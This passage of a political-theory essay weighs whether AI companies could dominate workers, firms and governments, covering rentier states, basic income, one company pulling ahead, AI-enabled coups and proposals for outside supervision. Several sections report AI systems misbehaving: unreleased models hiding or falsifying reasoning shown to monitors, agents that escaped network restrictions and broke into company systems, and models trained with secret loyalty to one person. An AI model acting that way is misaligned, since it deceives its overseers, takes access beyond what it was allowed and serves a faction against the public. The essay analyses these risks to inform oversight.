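On these assumptions, AI companies could put pressure on other firms and on governments. A firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back, so its supplier can raise the price and take much of what the firm had gained, which economists call the hold-up problem. A supplier could also deliberately worsen the AI agents of a firm that had offended it, and the firm might never be able to prove that this was deliberate. A government that has lost its income tax would have to negotiate with the AI companies over what they pay, and Carvalho expects them to gain a say in how it spends the money. They could also cut off a whole country, which he compares to a national strike. The power to stop the economy by withholding work would have passed from workers to the owners of AI.

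Carvalho adds that people may become less capable while AI improves. Suppose a program that used to beat half of human coders now beats 85 per cent of them. A school student who hears this is less likely to learn to code, so the same program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved.

He also considers what would happen if human-level AI were cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this look more likely in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that it had apparently trained at low cost, and open-weight models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones. If AI were cheap, AI companies would lose most of their power over customers, but employers still wouldn't need workers. People would then depend on whoever owned land, factories and money instead of on three or four AI companies.

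The assumption about motives is the easiest to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work and could not hurt the economy by striking, yet they have done well. Carvalho himself reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits. They vote, and politicians are afraid to offend them. But pensioners also have working relatives, and the workers who pay for their benefits expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well the system would survive if almost everyone were a recipient.

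Owners might also need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses a formal model to examine how automation could cause an economic decline that hurts the owners of capital and technology as well as workers. In the model, people buy different things as they get richer, and technology becomes more efficient at larger scale. If owners depend this much on mass markets, they share a reason to keep the public able to spend, though each would prefer the others to pay for it. Carvalho thinks the richest could do without customers. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would grow the family's food and build its houses. Since the family would sell nothing, the government would have no sales, wages or profits to tax.

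*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress had not stopped by late 2026, but the objection is fair against an argument that depends on every step following from the last. If AI remained bad at even a few tasks that every business needs, the people who could do them would keep some bargaining power.

### What oil states suggest

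Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live on income that their citizens do not earn, usually from oil sales. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Laine, argues that AI would give every government the same incentives. A state that lives on oil or AI profits gets no financial return from educating its people, because it does not depend on taxing what they earn.

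Their main evidence is Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend on the public when they believe they must to stay in power.

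The comparison shows that people can depend on somebody else's revenue without being poor. Parents in Oman were much better off than parents in Equatorial Guinea, but neither could make their ruler spend the money on clinics. Norway is more encouraging because its citizens can vote the government out, even though about 30 per cent of the government's revenue comes from oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that countries should secure their checks on AI wealth before the wealth arrives.

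Rich countries are still far from being rentier states. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes on companies of all kinds provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 75 per cent of the Saudi government's revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching company taxes' share of revenue, because it would rise as governments came to depend on AI companies. They also expect AI to be worse for citizens than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because rulers of oil states still need people to work the wells and guard them.

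### Wage labour before AI

Workers depended on owners for a living long before AI. Marx wrote in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a worker may leave any capitalist he likes, but cannot leave the capitalist class as a whole without giving up his existence. American labour republicans made the same complaint later in the century, and wanted workers to own and run their workplaces cooperatively. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, Gourevitch defends them against modern republicans who think it is enough to give everyone an income to fall back on. He argues that freedom at work also requires control over productive assets and the organisation of work.

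In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers, since they give orders and punish disobedience, and that this government is private because the workers have no say in it. Her examples include shop staff who queue unpaid while their employer searches their bags, and American employers' freedom to dismiss people for what they say outside work. She accepts management but wants workers to have a voice in it, for instance through seats on company boards, as in Germany.

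The nineteenth-century workers Marx wrote about had some power over the factory owners they depended on. An owner could replace any particular worker, but owners needed workers in general, so a big enough strike hurt them. If AI did most of the work, owners would no longer need workers in general, and they could ignore the people without jobs who depended on them for income.

People who still have jobs would feel the effect earlier. Suppose an accountant earns 5,000 a month and her employer could replace her with software that costs 500, but keeps her because he likes her. Employment statistics would show no change, but she would be wise to laugh at his jokes and not complain about unpaid overtime. She therefore fails the eyeball test even though she still earns her full salary.

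### Whether this would be a new feudalism

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that capitalism has already given way to a system in which rent has replaced profit as the main source of economic power. He compares platforms such as Amazon to feudal estates. Sellers pay the platform's owner for access to customers, much as peasants paid a lord for access to land, and users produce valuable data for the owner without pay.

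The writer Evgeny Morozov had already criticised this view in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argues that companies like Google invest heavily, make products and compete for profit, as capitalists do. Capitalism has always relied on monopoly, state support and unpaid resources as well as wage labour, so finding these in the technology industry does not show that capitalism has ended. *Technology, Inequality and the Democratizing of Innovation* (Nemirovsky, 2024) considers a third possibility, that the digital economy has revived an early form of capitalism, the "putting-out" system, in which merchants controlled production by people who worked at home. Today's leading technology companies similarly leave much of the work to outside suppliers, and earn high profits from patents, copyrights and other intangible assets while employing few people.

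Morozov's description fits the AI companies better. An AI company that stopped spending on new models would soon lose its customers, whereas a lord could collect rent on land his family had held for centuries. Varoufakis is right that control over access can be more valuable than selling a product, but a capitalist can have that control too.

The disagreement affects whether breaking up the platforms looks like a good remedy. If platforms have replaced markets with private estates, a breakup might restore a market in which people are free. If this is ordinary capitalism, people could still depend on owners as a class after a breakup, as Marx thought they did when there were thousands of factories. Neither description quite fits an economy without workers. Carvalho points out that a feudal lord needed stewards, clerks, blacksmiths and peasants, and by custom owed them protection. An owner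 served by machines would need none of them, so calling this feudalism makes it sound safer for ordinary people than it would be.

### The evidence on jobs and wages

Early reports about AI's effect on jobs are mixed. Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that AI had begun to reduce companies' hiring of analysts and cause layoffs. Carvalho cites studies in which AI made people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. Both could be true, because a company whose staff get more done may keep them all but hire fewer new people.

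A fall in office employment would fit the first step of the argument, in which employers need fewer people for mental work, but would be weak evidence that AI was responsible. Companies may have cut jobs because they hired too many office workers during the pandemic, or because borrowing became more expensive. A better test would compare similar companies that did and did not adopt AI, or occupations that are alike except in how much of the work AI can do.

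Job counts also miss people like the accountant, who keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. Labour's share of national income would be more informative, but the sources disagree about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable, while Carvalho cites research that found the American share at its lowest since the Great Depression. Either way, workers still receive far more than they would in the case these writers fear.

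Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes three views of AI's effect on jobs: it hollows them out, reshapes them gradually, or creates new ones. He adds that all three could happen at once, and that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing which is right. The argument about domination also favors acting early, because workers can bargain for protection only while employers still need them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they could lose most of their bargaining power.

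### Competition and the freedom to leave

The political theorist Robert Taylor thinks republicans should celebrate markets, because a worker or customer who can easily leave has no master. His paper *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) starts with the opposite case, a town with one employer, which Butte, Montana, nearly was under the Anaconda copper company. Such an employer pays workers less than they add to its revenue, and they have to put up with whatever else its managers do, because they have nowhere else to go.

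If there are many employers and workers lose nothing by changing jobs, they will leave an employer that underpays or bullies them, and no employer can set wages at will. Managers still give orders, but Taylor compares accepting a job to letting a chef choose one's meal. The diner leaves the decision to the chef that evening and can eat elsewhere the next day. Pettit agrees that nobody would be at the mercy of a master in a well-functioning labour market. He thinks Marx's talk of wage slaves made sense where employers could jointly blacklist a worker and losing a job meant destitution.

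Taylor does not expect markets to reach this state on their own, so he wants strict antitrust enforcement, grants to help people move or start a business, and possibly a basic income. He is wary of giving workers more voice through unions or regulators, because unions and regulators can also dominate people. In *Commercial Republicanism* (2024), he describes the underlying idea as using a properly structured commercial society to minimise domination by the state and by other citizens.

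Anderson says that calling workers free because they can quit is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Taylor can reply that emigrating was expensive and risky, and that a dictator would soon have to treat his subjects better if they could all move to a neighboring country for free. His argument implies that AI customers are safe if they can switch suppliers cheaply. The invented firm in the first section was much safer once a rival had cut the firm's switching cost from 4 million to 500,000.

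That firm still employed people who understood its work. Once it dismisses them, it can switch AI suppliers but can no longer do without AI. Competition then protects it only from demands that other suppliers would not make. Antitrust authorities could help by requiring suppliers to let customers take their data and custom software with them when they switch, which would fit Taylor's approach.

Suppliers may also offer much the same terms. Carvalho thinks they could easily collude if governments limited their number and relaxed antitrust law. The number of companies can also overstate how much choice customers have. He imagines an investor who buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion, which buys 51 per cent of ten smaller companies, each of which does the same. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion with a stake of about $90 billion, and customers who move between them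 are still dealing with the same investor. Taylor would agree that this is domination. In *Exit Left*, his 2017 book, he criticises Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe for agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. The agreement kept engineers from using the freedom to leave that he values.

Competition can also lead employers to offer the same terms, which is harder for Taylor to answer. In his ideal market, every employer pays the same wage for the same work because none can pay less and keep its staff. If AI can do the work for less than a person needs to live on, competition will push the wage below that level. Drago and Laine cite researcher Matthew Barnett's estimate of a one in three chance that this happens before 2045. No employer would have set the wage, so on Taylor's account no employer would dominate the workers. But the workers would still need someone to support them, and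 that person or institution could dominate them.

The freedom to leave works as a threat only if the other side loses something. A miner who left a competitive mine took his labour with him, but an AI company loses nothing when people it does not employ leave. Taylor acknowledges in *Exit Left* that his model has limits for dependent members of a household, such as children and elderly people. In the economy these writers imagine, most adults would be similarly dependent.

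### Whether a guaranteed income would end the dependence

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Pettit calls being able to leave a job and fall back on a basic income the most effective protection against employers. An accountant with that option would not have to laugh at her boss's jokes to protect her income. Because the payment is unconditional, officials could not threaten to stop it if she refused a job or missed an appointment.

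A basic income would free a worker from her employer, but the government would have to fund it. In the example of the three AI companies, paying 20 million people 12,000 a year would cost 240 billion, more than half of the government's revenue. If one company left, the government would lose 60 billion in revenue and have to find the money elsewhere or cut each person's payment by 3,000 a year. Ministers who knew this would hesitate to regulate the company even if it never threatened to leave, just as someone under Pettit's standby control is careful around the doorkeeper.

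Drago and Laine doubt that governments would offer a generous income, since countries that taxed AI heavily to pay for it could fall behind those that did not. They expect people to rely, at best, on "benevolent charity" from the powerful. Carvalho thinks elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer needed workers. Both arguments treat voters as nearly powerless, which the pensioners' success gives some reason to doubt. But Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while losing much of their meaning, as politicians left more decisions to AI systems and the state became better able to prevent protests.

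Who controls the payment matters more than how large it is. An AI company that paid people voluntarily could stop next month, so recipients would depend on its goodwill, as they would under a kindly master. A payment that parliament set each year would be safer, because voters could punish a government for cutting it. It would be safer still if courts enforced it as a legal right and the money came from many sources, including taxes on things that cannot move abroad, such as land. Nemirovsky would extend the idea of a land tax to the digital economy. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, which would put people who live on the payment among those who decide on it. A citizen-owned fund would go further by giving people a claim as owners.

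A guaranteed income therefore shifts people's dependence from employers to the state, and partly to the companies that fund the state. This is an improvement where the state answers to its citizens and the companies answer to the state. But it doesn't give people control over the assets they live on, which is what the labour republicans wanted. Someone with a secure 12,000 a year can refuse a bad job, but has no more say in what the AI companies build.

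### The five questions

Whoever controls most people's income can interfere in nearly everything those people do, including where they live and whether they can afford to move. Fear of losing that income could stop people from speaking out, joining a political party or suing, even if no one forbids it.

A household might be able to change AI suppliers in an afternoon, but it would need land or savings to do without the income that AI pays for. A firm that had dismissed its staff would need years to rebuild its workforce.

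Strikes would lose most of their force, so people would rely on elections and courts. These would work best in the countries where the AI companies have their headquarters and data centres. A government elsewhere could pass a tax law, but a company with no staff or property there could ignore it, or withdraw the service the country's economy depended on.

If a few companies stayed ahead in AI, they would be identifiable dominators, especially if they could act together. There might be no one to identify as a dominator if AI became cheap. Pettit would then look for particular owners or officials with power over particular people, while Gourevitch would say that the distribution of property was enough for those who had none to be dominated.

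A state that paid everyone's income could punish its critics by stopping their payments, so the payments would need protection from ministers as well as companies. Taylor's remedies would give officials less power, but courts would still need to restrain an antitrust authority strong enough to break up AI companies. Worker ownership would spread control more widely among workers, but it would not help people without jobs, who might find a cooperative of AI engineers no easier to bargain with than a corporation.

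## One company far ahead of its rivals

A customer or a government can play AI companies off against one another only while several of them are about equally good. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways that might change. In one, a single company builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and is able to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. In another, an international inspectorate polices the most powerful AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. In the third, the leading laboratories merge their research, on the model of CERN, the European physics centre. The Information reported the briefing, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises the three outcomes.

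Altman called the last outcome terrible and seems to have preferred the inspectorate. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* notes that the melting need not be literal, since a company could stop its rivals from getting chips. According to Infobae, Altman said he had included this outcome only for completeness, and OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to support. In July he had said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if that made the world safer for a while. But Inc. Russia reports that he also told staff OpenAI could not risk giving ground to its rivals. If every leading company thinks this, they will all keep racing towards an outcome that none of them wants a rival to reach.

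Altman called the last outcome the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that burns every GPU in the world, as an example of how drastic an act it might take to stop careless developers from building an AI that kills everyone, though he said he would not actually choose this act. Still, his example shows that a company could disable its rivals for what it sincerely believed was a good reason, and everyone else would then depend on its judgement.

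### How a lead could grow

AI already does part of the research that produces the next AI. A company with a better model can therefore do this research faster, which gives it an even better model. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI designs its own successors without human help.

A leading company can speed up its research without pulling further ahead of its rivals. Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, with one four months ahead, and the leader's AI then doubles the leader's pace. The table shows the gap a year later, measured in months of progress at the original pace.

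| What the rival does | Gap after a year | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old pace | 16 months | 16 months |
| Doubles its pace after three months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Doubles its pace at once | 4 months | 2 months |

The leader gets far ahead only if it keeps the speed-up to itself. If the rival copies it after three months, the rival ends up fewer calendar months behind than at the start, but the capability gap between the two companies' models has grown by three-quarters.

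A company can also widen the gap by keeping its best model for its own use. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, expect that such unequal access could develop slowly or through a burst of self-improvement. It could also appear instantly if someone hacked the models or secretly made them loyal to one person.

A better model gives its owner much more power over people once it can replace those whose cooperation the owner needs. Dean Ball fears rulers who no longer need soldiers or officials. The same concern applies to companies, because chief executives have always depended on boards and senior staff. OpenAI's staff rescued their chief executive in 2023, but if AI could do their work, they could no longer rescue or restrain a chief executive.

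### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power. They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The condition about entrenchment is close to what republicans mean by uncontrolled power, but they would object to the condition about use. Stead and Hobbs think power has to be exercised before it does harm, so their definition excludes a company that could cut any country off from chips and money but never did. On Pettit's definition, that company would dominate everyone, however generous it was. Stead and Hobbs's narrower definition is useful for deciding which dangers to prevent first, but a society could lose its freedom well before all three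 conditions were met.

### AI-enabled coups

A company that led in AI would still not command an army or a police force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers to carry them out and other people to stand aside. The paper describes three ways AI could reduce that need.

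A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally and obey him even when he breaks the law.

Another is secret loyalty, which suits a company better because it requires access to the model's training. An executive could train a model to serve the executive while appearing to serve its users. If the government's tests missed this, the government might itself put the model into weapons and offices. The model might then help train its successors and pass the loyalty on.

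The last is exclusive access. If only one group had the strongest AI, it could assign huge numbers of copies to planning, hacking, weapons design and propaganda, and its opponents would have nothing comparable to respond with.

Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to ban the use of AI for coups, to check models for secret loyalties and to share access to the strongest systems among several parties who can watch one another. Anthropic already tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, but this rule would not restrain a version that the company or a rogue employee had trained without it.

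The analysis shows that such coups are conceivable and identifies precautions that would help, but it gives no good reason to think one is close. Each route requires AI that can do most of what soldiers, officials or strategists do, and the secret loyalty route also requires a conspiracy inside the company to go unnoticed. The Pentagon had a milder version of the same worry when it feared that a malicious Anthropic could hide faults in a new model.

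### Models held back from release

Anthropic and OpenAI already have exclusive access to models far more powerful than any they have released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who also said that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

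The companies might also offer outsiders products built on a model, such as tools for science or business, without giving them the model's full abilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use. Anthropic likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if this hurts the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

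A company that withholds a model for safety gets the same exclusive use of it as one that withholds it to beat competitors. Nobody outside Anthropic could use the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the next such model were better at hacking or at designing AI, Anthropic alone would have that advantage, even without seeking it. Releasing the model would end the advantage but could hurt many people if its makers cannot control it.

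However, this evidence indicates that Anthropic and OpenAI both have AI well ahead of what the public can use. It provides little information about whether either company is pulling ahead of the other.

### How fast Anthropic is improving

The best evidence on the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

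METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

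The main figure is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so even a firm estimate of 2 would not show how far ahead of OpenAI or Google Anthropic was. If all three had doubled their pace, their positions would resemble the bottom row of the table, where the leader gains nothing.

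Outsiders could hardly have noticed the acceleration on their own. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, since a general acceleration could make AI more dangerous. But keeping the method secret would also help a leading company move from the bottom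 row of the table to the top one.

The Indian Express reports that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting human researchers, who remain in control of the work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI would soon play a larger role. McCandlish wrote in the same reply that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

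Anthropic did not have fully self-improving AI by October 2026. OpenAI had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 but now describes a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. METR nevertheless saw no major obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

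### The gap to open-weight models

A company's lead gives it less power if people can get something nearly as good elsewhere. Open-weight models offer the best protection, because their makers cannot take them back once others have copies. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated how far these models lagged behind closed ones. For each open model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that this lag was mostly between two and six months.

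The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, with a score of 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months in September, and the research group Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models may therefore be less capable in practice than their scores on public tests suggest.

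These studies can only compare models available outside the companies. If a company keeps its best model internal for four months, the open models are about four months further behind the real leader than the studies indicate. If METR is right about how much Anthropic's pace has accelerated, a three-month lag also now represents as much progress as a six-month lag used to.

People who have a copy of a model may also be unable to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on Mozilla's chart. A government or large company could run the strongest open models, but a household would depend on a supplier to run one for it.

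### Whether one company could keep its lead

The evidence suggests that a small group of companies is several months ahead of everyone else and may be extending its lead, but it doesn't establish that any one of them is moving far ahead of the others. One company could quickly do so if it automated its research first and kept the method secret, though other parties still control much of what it would need.

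Chips are the clearest example. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the computing capacity used for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could not take away anyone's GPUs without help from some of these companies. Google is better placed to do so, because it builds frontier models, designs its own chips and owns data centres. But suppliers can also favour a leader instead of restraining it, and a single contract reserving most of the next generation of chips would bring about much of what Altman feared.

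Governments can intervene as well. Inc. Russia reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company then temporarily closed access to it. This is strong evidence that today's leading AI companies are not already beyond control, but weaker evidence that a government could control a future leader whose AI it relied on for defence.

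The companies might also restrain themselves. In September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR was studying the acceleration at Amodei's own company at the time. OpenAI is also working on limits for AI that continuously improves itself, an effort it calls "pacing 2.0", according to Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*. If the leaders slowed down, open models would have time to catch up. But a company that thought a rival was cheating would have a strong reason to speed up again.

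A lasting monopoly therefore looks possible but less likely than continued control by a few companies. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate the probability, because the most important facts concern models and methods that the companies keep secret.

### Whether this is already domination

If one company did reach the position Altman described, there would be little doubt that it dominated people. It could interfere in almost any choice and nobody could stop it, so it would dominate them whatever its reasons. Republican theorists have more trouble judging the present, when such a company is only a possibility.

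Pettit's *Republicanism* supports the view that nobody is dominated yet. He holds that domination requires a capacity to interfere that is more or less ready for use, unlike the musical talent of someone who has never picked up an instrument. He thinks republicans should guard against capacities that could develop into domination, but he does not count them as domination itself. In late 2026 no AI company could shut down its rivals or defy a major government. If a chance of gaining such power were enough for domination, every ambitious general would already dominate the country, and republicans would face a version of Simpson's objection that everyone is always unfree.

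Someone could argue that the domination has already begun because the companies control whether the capacity develops. Suppose a man is building a cannon that will be able to hit any house in his village. If the villagers can inspect it and take it apart, they have little to fear. But if he keeps it behind a wall they have no right to pass, they already depend on his decision whether to finish it, because they won't be able to stop him once it is finished. On this view, people depend in the same way on the companies that decide which models to train, how to use them internally and how much outsiders may know.

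The villagers are complaining that the man already has the power to put them at risk. Whether that counts as domination depends on how broadly one understands interference. For Pettit, interference has to remove, penalise or misrepresent an option, and an unfinished cannon does none of these unless the man uses it to threaten people. Laborde's account, on which people are unfree when they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, fits their complaint better. But anyone who adopts it has to consider how large the risk is, which Pettit and Lovett wanted to avoid.

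For AI, Pettit's answer better describes the power to shut down rivals, because nobody has that power. But companies can race to acquire it, and the people who would lose most have little control over that race. Governments can still inspect and restrict the companies, so the power to race is only partly uncontrolled, though it would become less controlled if the companies' secrecy left officials unable to judge when to act. Pettit's followers and Laborde's would disagree about whether to call this domination, but both have reason to want the checks in place early.

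### The five questions

A company with a decisive lead could decide whether its rivals stayed in business and whether other countries could run or defend their economies. If it took over a state, it could interfere in everything that state's citizens did. The leading companies of 2026 have much less power, but they already decide who may use the strongest models.

A customer who leaves a frontier company today can fall back on a model a few months older, if somebody can run it. If one company had a decisive lead, a country that left it might have no adequate substitute. A company strong enough to take over states could also stop the country from leaving.

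Chip suppliers, rivals and governments can all restrain a company before it gets too far ahead, but they would find this much harder afterwards. To act in time, they need to know when a lead is forming, and that can depend on the company's cooperation. METR, for example, learned about Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic gave it access.

Whoever controlled the winning company, whether one founder or a board, would be the dominator. Until one company wins, competition puts pressure on all of them, including those whose leaders would prefer to slow down.

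A government that seized the leading company to prevent a monopoly would then hold the monopoly itself, and it would also have an army. Publishing the strongest models would end exclusive access, but it would also make them available to people who might use them to attack others. Sharing access among parties who can check one another avoids both problems only if no party can shut the others out.

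## Private AI under public supervision

Many people who accept private ownership of AI want outsiders to have a right to the kind of access that Anthropic chose to give METR, and some also want outsiders to be able to stop a company. Republican theorists can agree in principle, because power does not dominate people who effectively control it. For example, a bank that holds people's savings does not dominate them if a supervisor can inspect its books and close it down.

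By December 2026 the United States had three models for supervising AI companies: rules the companies set for themselves, a voluntary accord with the White House, and several bills that Congress had not passed. The models differ most in what someone outside a company could stop it from doing.

### What counts as control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision. These people must be able to act in time to change the outcome, and must have something to lose if they don't. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish a report does not have control in this sense.

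The definition concerns institutions as much as machines. A company's technical ability to shut a model down protects nobody unless someone has the information, independence and authority to order the shutdown. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in some of the record-keeping they recommend, but the definition is useful without the tools.

Even detection is difficult. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'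 systems. If insiders can take two months to recognise such a breach, an outsider who looks only at finished models has little chance of catching one early.

### The companies' own rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, both because of the OpenAI incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the incident could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

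His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI.

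Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Violations would be much easier to detect because the evaluators could see unreleased models and tell whether the company was keeping a promise to slow down. But they could not halt anything, and the company's executives would still decide whether to release a model, on whatever grounds they chose.

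Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks, as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision effective. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and then freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI evaluators from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and give someone outside each company the authority to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

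Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. But a federal agency oversees FINRA, which can expel member firms. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody had set out what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

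Meta opposed the idea. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reports that he also advised Trump against a standards body. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise wanted companies to get the engineering right internally instead of slowing down, though he would let independent evaluators ask questions.

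Smaller competitors also have reason to be suspicious, because the three leading companies could write standards that they already meet and that newcomers would struggle to afford. Customers could lose too. They are safer when the companies compete, and a permanent forum would make it easier for the companies to act as what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. An agreement to delay dangerous models might be worth that risk, but if the body answered only to its members, they could use the same meetings to protect themselves from competition.

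### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the administration does. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

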